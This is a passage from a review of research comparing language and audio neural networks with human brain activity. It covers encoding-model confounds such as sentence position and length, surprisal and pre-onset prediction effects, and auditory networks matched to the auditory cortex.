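This guess explains a share $2\varphi^2/(1+\varphi^2)=0.4$ of the variance, for a correlation of 0.63, although there is no response to language to predict.

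The regression is fitted to reproduce the brain responses to the training sentences. If the model's activations for a test sentence resemble those for neighboring sentences in the training set, the predicted response will resemble the responses to those neighbors, even though the regression doesn't receive those responses as inputs. GPT-2 XL produces similar activations for nearby sentences because its input for each sentence includes the earlier ones in the passage.

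*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a model that contains no words. The model gives each sentence its own feature, then blurs these features within each passage, so neighboring sentences have overlapping features but sentences from different passages share none. With the random split, it predicted the passage dataset better than GPT-2 XL did. In the later, larger analysis by Hadidi and colleagues, it accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passage dataset, over 50% in the electrode dataset and nearly all in the story dataset.

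Some of that shared variance may still come from language, since sentences in one passage share a topic, but the random split cannot separate the two sources. Holding out whole passages for testing can separate them, because the wordless model has no information from training about a new passage and its score falls to zero. GPT-2 XL's scores also fell in this test but stayed above zero.

With this stricter split, Hadidi and colleagues no longer found the relation between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity among models that use context. Models that read from left to right also lost their consistent advantage over models that see the whole sentence. Part of that advantage had come from using only the last token, which suits left-to-right models better. In the passage dataset, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL had scored highest with the random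 split, but the middle layers scored highest with the strict one.

### Position and word count

Strict splits don't remove cues that recur from one passage to the next. The brain may respond differently to the first sentence of any passage than to the fourth, or more strongly to longer sentences. Feghhi and colleagues measured how much of the brain activity in the passage dataset such cues could predict, then added richer descriptions of the text. The table shows the average share of variance predicted in the language network for new passages, without correction for noise.

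| Predictors | Variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 2.2% |
| Position, length and static word embeddings | 3.2% |
| The same, plus word senses and grammatical structure | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.4% |
| All of these together | 3.8% |

In the analysis by Hadidi and colleagues, a simple description of the text, consisting of position, word count and static embeddings, predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved predictions in only 3.4% of voxels.

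These cues also explain why untrained models did so well. GPT-2 XL adds a different list of numbers at each position in the text, which marks position even when the numbers are random. One of its nonlinear steps also produces outputs that are positive on average, so their sum over a sentence grows with the number of words. Position and word count accounted for over 98% of the variance that the untrained model explained in each dataset. This removes the main evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like even without training.

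However, controlling for position can also remove the brain activity that researchers want to study. In the electrode dataset, activity rises from word to word as people build up the meaning of a sentence, so a position signal may stand in for that process. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the three datasets are small, which puts models with many activations at a disadvantage. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets had split the data at random, and studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that are better at predicting the next word are also better at predicting brain activity.

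Longer stories also contain simple cues that can predict brain activity. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* identified a position signal in the first 100 seconds of each story and excluded those samples from the test. In *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026), word rate, the number of words per brain image, strongly predicted activity in auditory cortex and moderately predicted it in the language network. The unexpectedness of the words still predicted some activity in the language network after the effect of word rate was removed.

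*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a stricter set of controls to three other datasets, and no model passed. But only 35 of the 414 comparisons with controls had a positive correlation to begin with, so the procedure may have extracted too little from the models to test them fairly.

### Meaning, grammar and context

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a language model's predictions of brain responses depend on grammar and how much on word meaning. The study kept the brain responses to the 627 sentences of the passage dataset but changed the text given to the model by reordering the words, deleting some of them, or substituting other sentences that were more or less similar in meaning. The accuracy of the predictions depended mainly on the meanings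 of the content words, such as nouns and verbs, and much less on word order or function words such as "the" and "of".

Kauf and colleagues clearly reported that they used random splits. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word count accounted for about 55% of the variance explained by static word embeddings in this dataset, and over 80% of the variance explained by a representation of grammar. The dataset's sentences are therefore poorly suited to deciding between meaning and grammar.

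In *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023) trained some models on text stripped of its grammar and others on text stripped of its meaning, then compared both kinds with fMRI from people listening to a story. Most language regions were sensitive to both grammar and meaning, in different proportions. Grammar therefore helps to predict brain activity, even if word meaning often contributes more.

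The value of context is also less clear than the early studies suggested. Yang and colleagues used fMRI from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and tested each model on a ten-minute run held out from fitting. In all three languages, BERT predicted activity in many of the same areas, including regions well outside the language network. But static embeddings from FastText did as well as BERT or better. The correlations were small, with a maximum of 0.038 when averaged over a large brain network.

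Context did improve predictions within BERT. In 46 of 416 brain regions, the last layer predicted variance that the input embeddings could not, and the reverse was true in no region. Yang and colleagues gave BERT only one sentence of context, about 15 words on average, and the story has simple grammar. Context might help more with a harder text that has more to remember from earlier pages.

### Size and training

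*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* found that larger models predicted the brain better, at least up to 30 billion weights. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, and the correlation was about 15% higher for the largest model than for one with 125 million weights. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, used RSA to compare 23 models with the brain and also found that similarity increased with size.

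A larger model has more activations per token, though, so the regression has more predictors. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by selecting the same number of units from every model, usually the 128 that responded most selectively to sentences. Model size then no longer reliably predicted the score. The two findings are compatible because a larger model can predict voxel responses better without its most language-selective units being more brain-like.

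Schrimpf was a senior author of the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which also held out whole topics for testing. This stricter test halved the raw score of trained models on the passage dataset. Untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones, which AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute to the way transformers combine words across a sentence. However, their best untrained model included information about each word's position, and the split did not control for position or length, so Hadidi and colleagues' explanation still applies.

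AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, through training on about 300 billion tokens. For the first 128 million tokens, the models predicted brain activity about as well as untrained ones. Their prediction scores then rose sharply, peaked between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, and stayed level or fell. Scores on grammar tests improved over much the same period, while scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning continued to improve long afterwards. The researchers conclude that the language network mainly represents the rules and patterns of language rather than knowledge about the world. But a model also learns a great deal about word meanings in the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show that grammar explains the rise.

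The amount of training text matters because children learn language from far fewer words than most models do. Hosseini and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters in ten years, already predicted the passage dataset well. But they used random splits, under which the wordless model matches a fully trained GPT-2 XL. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that training on a similar number of tokens gave almost no gain over untrained models. Whether 100 million words are enough remains open until someone repeats the experiment with a strict split.

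Like image classifiers, language models become more like people only up to a point as they improve on their training objective. Early in training, the words that a model predicted poorly were increasingly those that slowed down 180 human readers, and the models that fit these reading times better also predicted brain activity better. This relation disappeared after about two billion tokens.

### Layers and timing

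Deeper network layers tend to match later areas of the visual system. Goldstein and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar order in time. They recorded from electrodes on the cortex while patients listened to a 30-minute story, then found how long after word onset each layer of GPT-2 XL best predicted the activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, part of the language network, deeper layers predicted activity best at later times. The order of the layers thus seemed to match the order of the brain's processing.

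The peaks could also occur in this order partly because the last layers of a next-word predictor carry information about the next word, and the brain responds to that word later than to the current one. This overlap could produce an ordered series of peaks without the brain performing the same steps as the model.

fMRI is too slow to test the timing, but it can show whether deeper layers match areas further from the sensory input. Reports conflict. Lei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Think like the Brain?*, compared 14 models with fMRI from people who heard a story, and found that models with better performance had more brain-like hierarchies. Yang and colleagues found no such progression. Most pairs of layers in BERT predicted most regions about equally well, although the activations themselves changed steadily from layer to layer. The best layer for a region in one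 language was often not the best in another, and GPT-2 gave similar results.

One reason may be that all the layers retain information about word meaning, so the regression can get it from any of them. *Back to the Feature* used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations down into many rarely active features, and compared these features with electrode recordings. Different features predicted different cortical regions. An analysis of the original activations had missed this because each activation mixes several features.

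### Who did what to whom

Two sentences can share nearly all their words and still describe different events. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) tested such sentences in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. They started with six sentences, including "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and made 108 from them by adding details, replacing words or swapping roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read each sentence four times during high-resolution fMRI.

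Fodor and colleagues used RSA to compare the brain responses with several kinds of model. The simplest averaged the static embeddings of a sentence's words, ignoring their order. Another represented the sentence as a graph of relations between the people and things in it. A hybrid model kept separate word embeddings for each role, such as the person acting and the thing acted on. Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, all these models and the transformers matched the language network to some degree, because most pairs differ in their words. The table covers only the 918 pairs in which both sentences came from the same starting sentence. It also shows how well each model matched similarity ratings from a separate group of 502 people.

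| Model | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers, average of five | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Embeddings separated by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative correlations arose because the models represented sentences with swapped roles almost identically, while the brain responded to them quite differently. Transformers did better than the plain average of word embeddings but worse than both models that represent roles explicitly.

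People's ratings of how similar the sentences were had a correlation of about zero with similarity in the language network's activity, so differences in that activity do not simply reflect differences in meaning as people judge it. The highest correlation in the language network was also only 0.07. However, Fodor and colleagues had predicted the order of the transformer, word-average and role-based models before the study, and the role-based model's correlation stayed positive when they controlled for visual similarity between the sentences.

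Language models do have information about roles. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* found that the overall pattern of a model's activity did not reflect roles, but that many attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer that carry out attention, did contain information about them. RSA gives most weight to the largest differences in the overall pattern. An encoding model could give more weight to a small amount of role information, just as reweighting improved the match between image networks and IT. Fodor and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that transformers arrange sentences differently from the brain, but a regression on the same data could still detect role information.

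### Shared content or shared processing

Language studies give the strongest support to the view that representational similarity is weak evidence of shared processing. A model with no information about words could reach a score that seemed to account for all the explainable activity in one dataset. Under stricter tests, position, length and the meanings of single words accounted for much of the remaining predictive performance. Two systems can represent all of these without processing sentences in the same way.

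Supporters of the shared-task view can point to *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), which trained models to predict brain activity poorly while keeping their ability to predict words in the same text. The models became worse at other language tasks, especially those on meaning and grammar. This suggests that the model activity that predicts brain activity is useful for such tasks. But if that model activity mostly represents word meanings, removing it would harm any language system, whether or not the system works like a brain.

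The results better fit a modest form of the universal-convergence view. Yang and colleagues found overlapping matches in three languages, with models trained in different ways. In *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024) predicted responses in the inferior frontal gyrus to words left out of the fit, using only how those words related to others in GPT-2's activations. Brains and models therefore seem to share some of the relations among word meanings, which both could have learned from how people use words.

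Poor predictions are also useful to researchers who want to use language models as tools for studying the brain. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined the brain responses that GPT-2 XL predicted poorly and found two main themes: social and emotional understanding, and common sense about the physical world. Further training on those subjects improved the predictions.

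## Whether the brain predicts upcoming words as language models do

Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts words, as language models do. This could mean that the brain responds less strongly to a word it had reason to expect, that it represents a word before hearing it (pre-activation), or that predicting the next word is its own learning objective. Only the first claim has strong support. Pre-activation during ordinary listening is unproven, and the match between brains and language models is poor evidence about how the brain learns.

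### Surprisal and the response to unexpected words

Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the word's probability given the words before it:

$$S(w_t)=-\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers used to estimate these probabilities by asking people to fill in missing words, which is impractical for a whole audiobook. A language model can estimate the probabilities for any text. If it splits a word into several tokens, the word's surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals.

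People process expected words more easily. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026) gives the example of a hiker with cold, wet feet who will never again buy a cheap pair of "boots" or "jeans". "Boots" is easier to process in this context.

In *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension*, Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues (2022) tested whether the brain tracks surprisal throughout a story or only where the next word is easy to guess. They used an hour of EEG from 19 people and nine hours of MEG from three people, all listening to audiobooks, and compared three regressions. The first used only control variables, such as word frequency, the sound of the speech and how hard a word's meaning was to fit into its context. The second added words' improbability, but only where the context left few options. The third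 added the surprisal of every word, and it predicted brain activity best, both across the EEG group and in each MEG listener. In the EEG, the effect peaked 400 milliseconds after a word began and resembled the N400, a negative voltage that researchers have long associated with unexpected words.

Brain responses also followed the logarithm of probability more closely than probability itself. Halving a word's probability always changes the logarithm by the same amount, whether the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/100 to 1/200. In plain probability, the first drop is 50 times as large as the second. A listener who guessed only one word would be equally wrong about an unlikely word and a very unlikely one, so the logarithmic effect suggests that listeners have graded expectations about many words at once.

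Consistent with earlier work, a 2026 study of natural listening led by Patrick Krauss and Achim Schilling found that more probable words evoked weaker responses, according to Bernstein Network's *Language processing*.

Heilbron and colleagues used GPT-2 only to measure how expected each word was, so these results don't depend on any resemblance between the model and the brain. But a response that comes after a word can't show that the brain had formed an expectation beforehand, because a surprising word may just be harder to fit into the sentence. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* treats the N400 mainly as a sign of this fitting process, which also happens with predictable words. Heilbron and colleagues controlled for one measure of how hard a word is to fit, but no single measure is likely to capture all of that difficulty.

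### Brain activity before the word

Researchers look for the expectation itself in brain activity before the word begins. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) first tested how well people can predict a natural story. Fifty people went through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guessed each of its 5,113 words from the ten before it. They were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". Words that were easy for people to predict were mostly easy for GPT-2 too (a correlation of 0.79).

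Nine patients with electrodes on or in the brain then listened to the podcast without being asked to guess anything. Goldstein and colleagues used each word's static embedding to predict activity at each moment before and after the word began. At 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere, a word's embedding predicted activity up to 800 milliseconds before the patients heard the word, a result called pre-onset encoding.

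When GPT-2 guessed a word wrongly, the embedding of its guess predicted the patients' brain activity before the word began, and the embedding of the word they actually heard predicted it afterwards. The patients seemed to have been expecting the word GPT-2 had guessed.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested for predictions beyond the next word, using fMRI from 304 people who listened to short stories. They predicted each person's brain activity from GPT-2's activations for the current word, then added the activations for a window of seven upcoming words. This raised the correlation with brain activity by 23% on average. The gain was largest when the window ended eight words ahead, about 3.15 seconds later. The distance that gave the largest gain was slightly longer in frontal areas than in temporal ones, and Caucheteux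 and colleagues concluded that the brain makes predictions over several timescales.

### The same effect in signals that cannot predict

Pre-onset encoding can arise even if the brain predicts nothing, because neighboring words are correlated. Suppose a listener's brain responds only to the current word. In a Sherlock Holmes story, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so the brain activity just before "Holmes" is often the response to "Sherlock". A regression can therefore learn to predict this earlier activity from the embedding of "Holmes", even though the listener did not anticipate the word.

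In the simplest case, each word has a single feature $x$ and evokes a response $y$, and the noise in the response is unrelated to the words. Then

$$\text{corr}(x_0,y_{-1})=\text{corr}(x_0,x_{-1})\times\text{corr}(x_{-1},y_{-1}),$$

where 0 marks the upcoming word and −1 the one before it. If neighboring words correlate at 0.3 and a word correlates with its own response at 0.2, the upcoming word correlates with the earlier response at 0.06. This is small, but easy to detect in a recording that covers tens of thousands of words.

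Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, showed that this problem arises in practice. They first reproduced pre-onset encoding in MEG recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. As in earlier work, the encoding was stronger for predictable words. They then repeated the analysis on signals that cannot predict upcoming words, including the sequence of static word embeddings and the sound of the narrator's voice. Both signals could still be predicted from the word that came next, and more accurately when that word was predictable. Predictable words are more closely tied to the words before them, so they carry more information about what the narrator has just said.

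A second MEG dataset supports this explanation. Its 27 participants heard computer-generated speech designed to reduce the acoustic traces that neighboring words leave on each other. Predictable words had no advantage in the sound of this speech and no reliable advantage in the listeners' brain responses.

Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. In one test they removed from each embedding the information it shared with the previous word's embedding, and in another they removed word pairs that occurred more than once. Pre-onset encoding remained in both tests. Schönmann and colleagues found that it also remains after similar corrections when the signal being predicted is the sound of the speech, including the sound of Goldstein's podcast. The corrected embedding of "Holmes" still identifies the word, so the regression can relearn which sounds tend to come before it.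 Random numbers assigned to each word also produce pre-onset encoding for this reason. Correcting the embeddings does not remove the correlations from the sound or from the brain's response to it.

The same objection applies to GPT-2's wrong guesses. GPT-2 computes each guess from the preceding words, so the guess carries information about those words whether or not the listener predicts the same word.

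One of the paper's reviewers asked whether prediction is simply picking up on correlations between words. Schönmann and colleagues replied that an audio recording contains all these correlations but doesn't predict anything. Another reviewer noted that some pre-activation might remain once the correlations are accounted for. Schönmann and colleagues agreed that this is possible. They proposed counting pre-onset encoding as evidence of prediction only if it is stronger in the brain than in the sound of the speech, which was not the case in their MEG data.

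That standard may be too strict for noisy recordings, since noise lowers correlations with the brain but not with a clean audio file. Electrodes in the brain could offer a fairer test, but the effects there are also small. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) found no reliable average gain from language-model features over control variables in the podcast recordings.

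### Comparing activity before and after the word

If the brain activates its representation of "Holmes" early, activity before the word should resemble activity after it. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, using the Sherlock Holmes MEG recordings and the podcast recordings. They fitted a regression to activity about 300 milliseconds after words began, when encoding was strongest, and used the same weights to predict earlier activity. The weights predicted activity in at most the last 400 milliseconds before a word. This overlap disappeared when they removed the correlation between brain activity before and after the word, but most of the ordinary encoding before word onset remained.

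Azizpour and colleagues also looked for the long-range forecasts that Caucheteux and colleagues had reported. Adding the next word's embedding improved predictions of brain activity only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, by which time the listener had usually started to hear the next word. Adding previous words helped from the start, so the brain seems to keep processing words after they end. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that the fMRI results differed because fMRI is slow and the analysis averaged words over about 1.5 seconds. Those results may reflect expectations about the general meaning of a passage, or correlations that the averaging introduced.

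The journal *eLife* published a version of the study in April 2026 but judged the evidence for its main conclusion incomplete. The editors noted that Azizpour and colleagues had not sufficiently addressed the possibility that the brain represents an expected word differently from a word it is hearing. If so, the two kinds of activity would not match even if the brain predicted constantly. The objection is reasonable, but it makes pre-activation harder to test, because researchers would no longer know what pattern to look for.

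Some evidence for pre-activation comes from experiments with specially designed sentences. *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions* describes an EEG experiment by Wang and colleagues in which sentences led people to expect either a living thing or an object. Before the expected word appeared, brain activity was more similar between sentences that pointed to living things than between those that pointed to objects. Azizpour and colleagues object that a one-second gap before the word may have encouraged people to guess in a way they normally would not. People can probably pre-activate some features of a word when a sentence strongly suggests it and they have time, but it is unknown whether they do so continuously in ordinary conversation.

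Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the earlier results. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (November 2025) includes next-word prediction before word onset among the principles for which researchers have begun to find evidence in the brain. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on Schönmann and colleagues' study, Antonello (2026) calls the route through correlated words a "mirage" and asks for experiments that test causes directly.

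### Next-word prediction as a learning objective

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. Language models also learn by correcting their predictions, so their match with the brain seemed to support the theory. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer another explanation: a model that learns to predict words has to discover features of language that are useful for almost everything else, including predicting brain activity.

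They took 97 representations of text from language models, translation models and other systems, and used each to predict fMRI responses from five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. They then scored each representation in three other ways and correlated these scores with how well it predicted the fMRI responses.

| What the representation is good at | Correlation with predicting the brain |
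|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Predicting the other representations | 0.864 |
| Predicting the features of an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

Representations with rich information about language do well at both next-word prediction and translation, and this shared cause explains the correlations far more plausibly than the idea that the brain is trained to predict the next word. If a high correlation were enough to identify the brain's objective, the correlation of 0.780 would mean that the listeners' brains were trained to translate into German, which none of them spoke fluently.

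Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2 Small. Its twelfth and last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth layer predicted brain activity better. To see whether the last layer added anything, they fitted regressions with the ninth layer, the twelfth layer and both together. Adding the twelfth layer to the ninth explained no significant additional activity anywhere in the cortex.

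This is weaker evidence than the comparison with translation, because the ninth layer already contains much of the information that the model uses to predict the next word. A brain could also learn by prediction without keeping its predictions in a form that fMRI can detect, or it could predict ideas rather than words. Antonello and Huth accept that their results are not evidence against predictive coding. But they object that if the theory is compatible with every such result, its supporters need to specify what would count against it.

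### Larger models and human reading times

If brains and language models shared an objective, one might expect better models to predict words more as people do. Reading times can test this, since people slow down at unexpected words. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion weights. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. For each model, they measured how much adding its surprisal improved a regression of reading times that already included basic properties such as word length and position in the sentence.

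Within each family, the smallest model improved the regression most, and larger models did progressively worse. The larger models underestimated reading times for nouns and adjectives, especially names. Oh and Schuler attribute this to the huge amount of text the models were trained on. Suppose an editorial mentions an obscure official. A large model whose training text included the name many times might give it a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit of surprisal, while a typical reader's expectation is closer to 1/64, or 6 bits. The model would then underestimate how much the reader slows down at the name.

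*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that, for most models of current sizes, the fit between surprisal and human reading times peaked after about two billion training tokens and then got worse.

These results show that a better next-word predictor is not always a better model of a reader. They are compatible with people learning by predicting words, because a person could learn that way and still know far fewer names than a model trained on much of the internet. The results also seem to conflict with *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, but that paper uses a model's activations, while reading-time studies use its surprisal. An encoding model can give little weight to activations that reflect knowledge people lack. A regression on reading times can't separate what the reader could have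 expected from what only the model knew, because surprisal is a single number.

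## Networks trained on sound and the auditory cortex

Researchers have also compared the brain with networks trained on sound, because most language models take in text, in which the words are already separate. A listener has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound that also carries voices, music and noise.

### From the ear to the cortex

The cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear, separates sound into frequencies. The auditory nerve carries these signals to the brainstem. They then pass through the inferior colliculus in the midbrain and a relay in the thalamus before reaching the primary auditory cortex, on a ridge of the temporal lobe called Heschl's gyrus. Neurons there respond mainly to particular frequencies and to how quickly the sound changes. Selective responses to speech and music appear in the surrounding non-primary areas, such as the superior temporal gyrus (STG).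 *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* notes that sound goes through more processing stages before the cortex than images do.

Some networks take in the raw waveform, for example as 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. Others take in a spectrogram, a map of the sound's energy at each frequency and moment. Whisper, a speech-to-text model from OpenAI, uses a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands and one column every 10 milliseconds, according to *Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates*. A 30-second clip becomes a table of 80 by 3,000 numbers. A cochleagram is a similar map that imitates the cochlea's processing, so designers who use one build the first step of hearing into the network by hand.

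### A network trained on words and music

Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, applied the approach that had worked in vision. They trained convolutional networks on cochleagrams to identify which of 587 words came in the middle of a two-second clip of speech, or which of 41 genres a clip of music belonged to. Background noise, such as a recording of a city street, made both tasks harder. They chose the final network from nearly 200 designs by task performance alone. Its first seven layers were shared by both tasks, and it then split into speech and music branches because sharing more layers hurt performance. Human auditory cortex also seems to process speech and music partly in separate areas.

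The network recognized words about as well as people did, and the same kinds and levels of noise made the task harder for both. People's accuracy across these conditions accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's accuracy. But Kell and colleagues acknowledge that any system with human-level accuracy might make similar errors if the errors come from the difficulty of the task. People usually fail to recognize model metamers, which are artificial sounds that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a natural sound does.

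To compare the network with the brain, Kell and colleagues used fMRI data from eight people who had heard 165 everyday sounds, most of them neither speech nor music. They fitted regressions on half of the sounds and tested them on the other half. The network accounted for 69.9% of the explainable variance in the median voxel of the auditory cortex. The standard model, a set of hand-designed filters that respond to changes in time and frequency, accounted for 55.1%. The same network with random weights did worse than the filters.

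Intermediate layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted those in non-primary areas. This order remained when Kell and colleagues left out all speech and music, but it disappeared when the network had random weights. In vision, the earliest layers tend to match V1. Kell and colleagues suggest that the primary auditory cortex matches later layers because sound has been processed more by the time it arrives there than visual input has when it reaches V1.

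The network also helped reveal a difference between primary and non-primary auditory cortex. Its deeper layers responded less to steady, noise-like sounds than to changing ones. In the fMRI data, non-primary areas showed the same pattern, while the primary cortex responded about equally to both.

### Which audio models match

In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023), Tuckute, Feather and colleagues tested whether these results hold for other networks. They compared 19 networks with the original fMRI data and with data from 20 more people who had heard the same sounds. Nine were public models built for purposes such as transcribing speech, separating voices or captioning sounds. The team trained the other ten themselves, using two architectures and several tasks.

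All ten of their own networks and about half of the public ones predicted responses in the auditory cortex better than the standard filters. When they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the architecture but destroys what the network has learned, every network predicted them less well than the filters.

The three public speech recognizers did worse than all the main networks that Tuckute and colleagues had trained. One possible reason is that engineers usually train recognizers on clean speech and remove noise with a separate system. When Tuckute and colleagues retrained their word and speaker networks without background noise, the predictions became worse in every comparison, even for responses selective for music. Khatami and Escabí (2020), in *Spiking network optimized for word recognition in noise predicts auditory system hierarchy*, had also found that training on words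 in noise reproduced several of the changes in neural coding between the auditory nerve and the cortex. These results fit the shared-task view, because animals rarely hear anything in silence.

Three of the training tasks used identical clips, each with a spoken word over a background sound. The tasks were to identify the word, the speaker or the background sound. Networks trained on words or speakers generally best predicted the speech-selective part of the brain's response. Those trained on background sounds, which included musical instruments, best predicted the parts selective for music and pitch. A network trained on all three tasks predicted each part about as well as the best single-task network. Because the three tasks differed only in their labels, these results are stronger evidence for the shared-task view than a ranking of unrelated models.

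The best network predicted about half of the variance among speech sounds in the speech-selective response, and about half of the variance among music clips in the music-selective one, so its good score did not come only from distinguishing speech from music.

Most of the 19 models accounted for 60% to 75% of the explainable variance under regression. Under RSA, most still beat the filters, but only slightly, and all were far below the noise ceiling. Regression and RSA largely agreed on which networks were better but only weakly on which layer best matched a region. The general trend from primary cortex to deeper layers is therefore well supported, but whether a particular layer corresponds to a particular area depends on the measure.

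### Learning from speech without labels

In *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022), Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues trained the network wav2vec 2.0 on 600 hours of unlabeled speech, which they consider comparable to what infants hear as they start to acquire language. The network receives a waveform with parts hidden and learns to pick the right content for each gap from a set of alternatives. The researchers compared it with fMRI from 412 people who had listened to audiobooks in English, French or Mandarin. The network predicted brain activity slightly better than the same architecture trained with labels for the speech sounds (a difference in correlation of 0.002).

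Much of this match had little to do with speech. In the STG and the neighboring superior temporal sulcus, an untrained network scored 67% as high as one trained on the listeners' own language, and a network trained only on non-speech sounds scored 87% as high. Millet and colleagues point out that the auditory cortex also constantly processes non-speech sounds, so it should be tuned to them.

Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022), in *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, found that the middle layers of several self-supervised networks predicted responses in the auditory cortex better than supervised networks did. Tuckute and colleagues got poor results from a version of wav2vec 2.0. The findings do not directly conflict, because that version had been trained to transcribe clean speech and most of Tuckute and colleagues' test sounds were not speech.

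In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (2023), Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the cortex of nine patients listening to 599 English sentences. They used simulated neurons for the auditory nerve and midbrain. The table compares HuBERT, a self-supervised network that predicts hidden stretches of speech, with a regression on hand-picked features such as pitch, loudness and speech sounds.

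| Area | Data | How far back in the sound the response depends | Extra variance predicted by HuBERT's best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | Simulated | up to about 100 ms | 40% |
| Inferior colliculus | Simulated | up to about 100 ms | 76% |
| Primary cortex (Heschl's gyrus) | Recorded | about 200 ms | 3%, not significant |
| STG | Recorded | 300 ms or more at some electrodes | 23% |

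The first two rows compare one model with another, so they are weaker evidence about the brain than the last two rows. The tenth of HuBERT's twelve transformer layers predicted the STG best. Layers whose attention followed the preceding speech sounds and syllables more closely also predicted the STG better, but this did not hold for the other three areas.

Li and colleagues then added recordings from three Mandarin speakers and trained a second HuBERT on Mandarin. The English network predicted English speakers' responses to English better than their responses to Mandarin. In Mandarin speakers, the Mandarin network predicted responses to Mandarin better than responses to English. A spectrogram alone predicted responses to the two languages about equally well in each group. Li and colleagues conclude that the STG represents information specific to the listener's language. But a network trained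 on English may describe English speech better, whoever is listening. Testing how well the English network predicts Mandarin speakers' responses to English would help separate these explanations.

### A hundred hours of conversation

Most of these experiments used short clips or stories read aloud. For *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* (2025), Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded four epilepsy patients around the clock as they talked with family, friends and hospital staff. The recordings include about 50 hours each of listening and speaking, with 520,209 words in total.

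For every word, they took activations from three parts of Whisper: the input layer (acoustic), the top of the sound-processing encoder (speech), and the text-producing decoder (language). They reduced each set to 50 numbers and used it to predict activity at 644 electrodes during conversations they had left out of the fit. The table gives the number of electrodes with significant predictions.

| | Acoustic | Speech | Language |
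|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 46 | 186 | 135 |
| Speaking | 64 | 274 | 154 |

The highest correlations were about 0.50, which means the predictions explained about 25% of the variance at those electrodes. Speech activations gave better predictions than language activations in the superior temporal gyrus and in areas for movement and touch, but worse ones in the inferior frontal gyrus.

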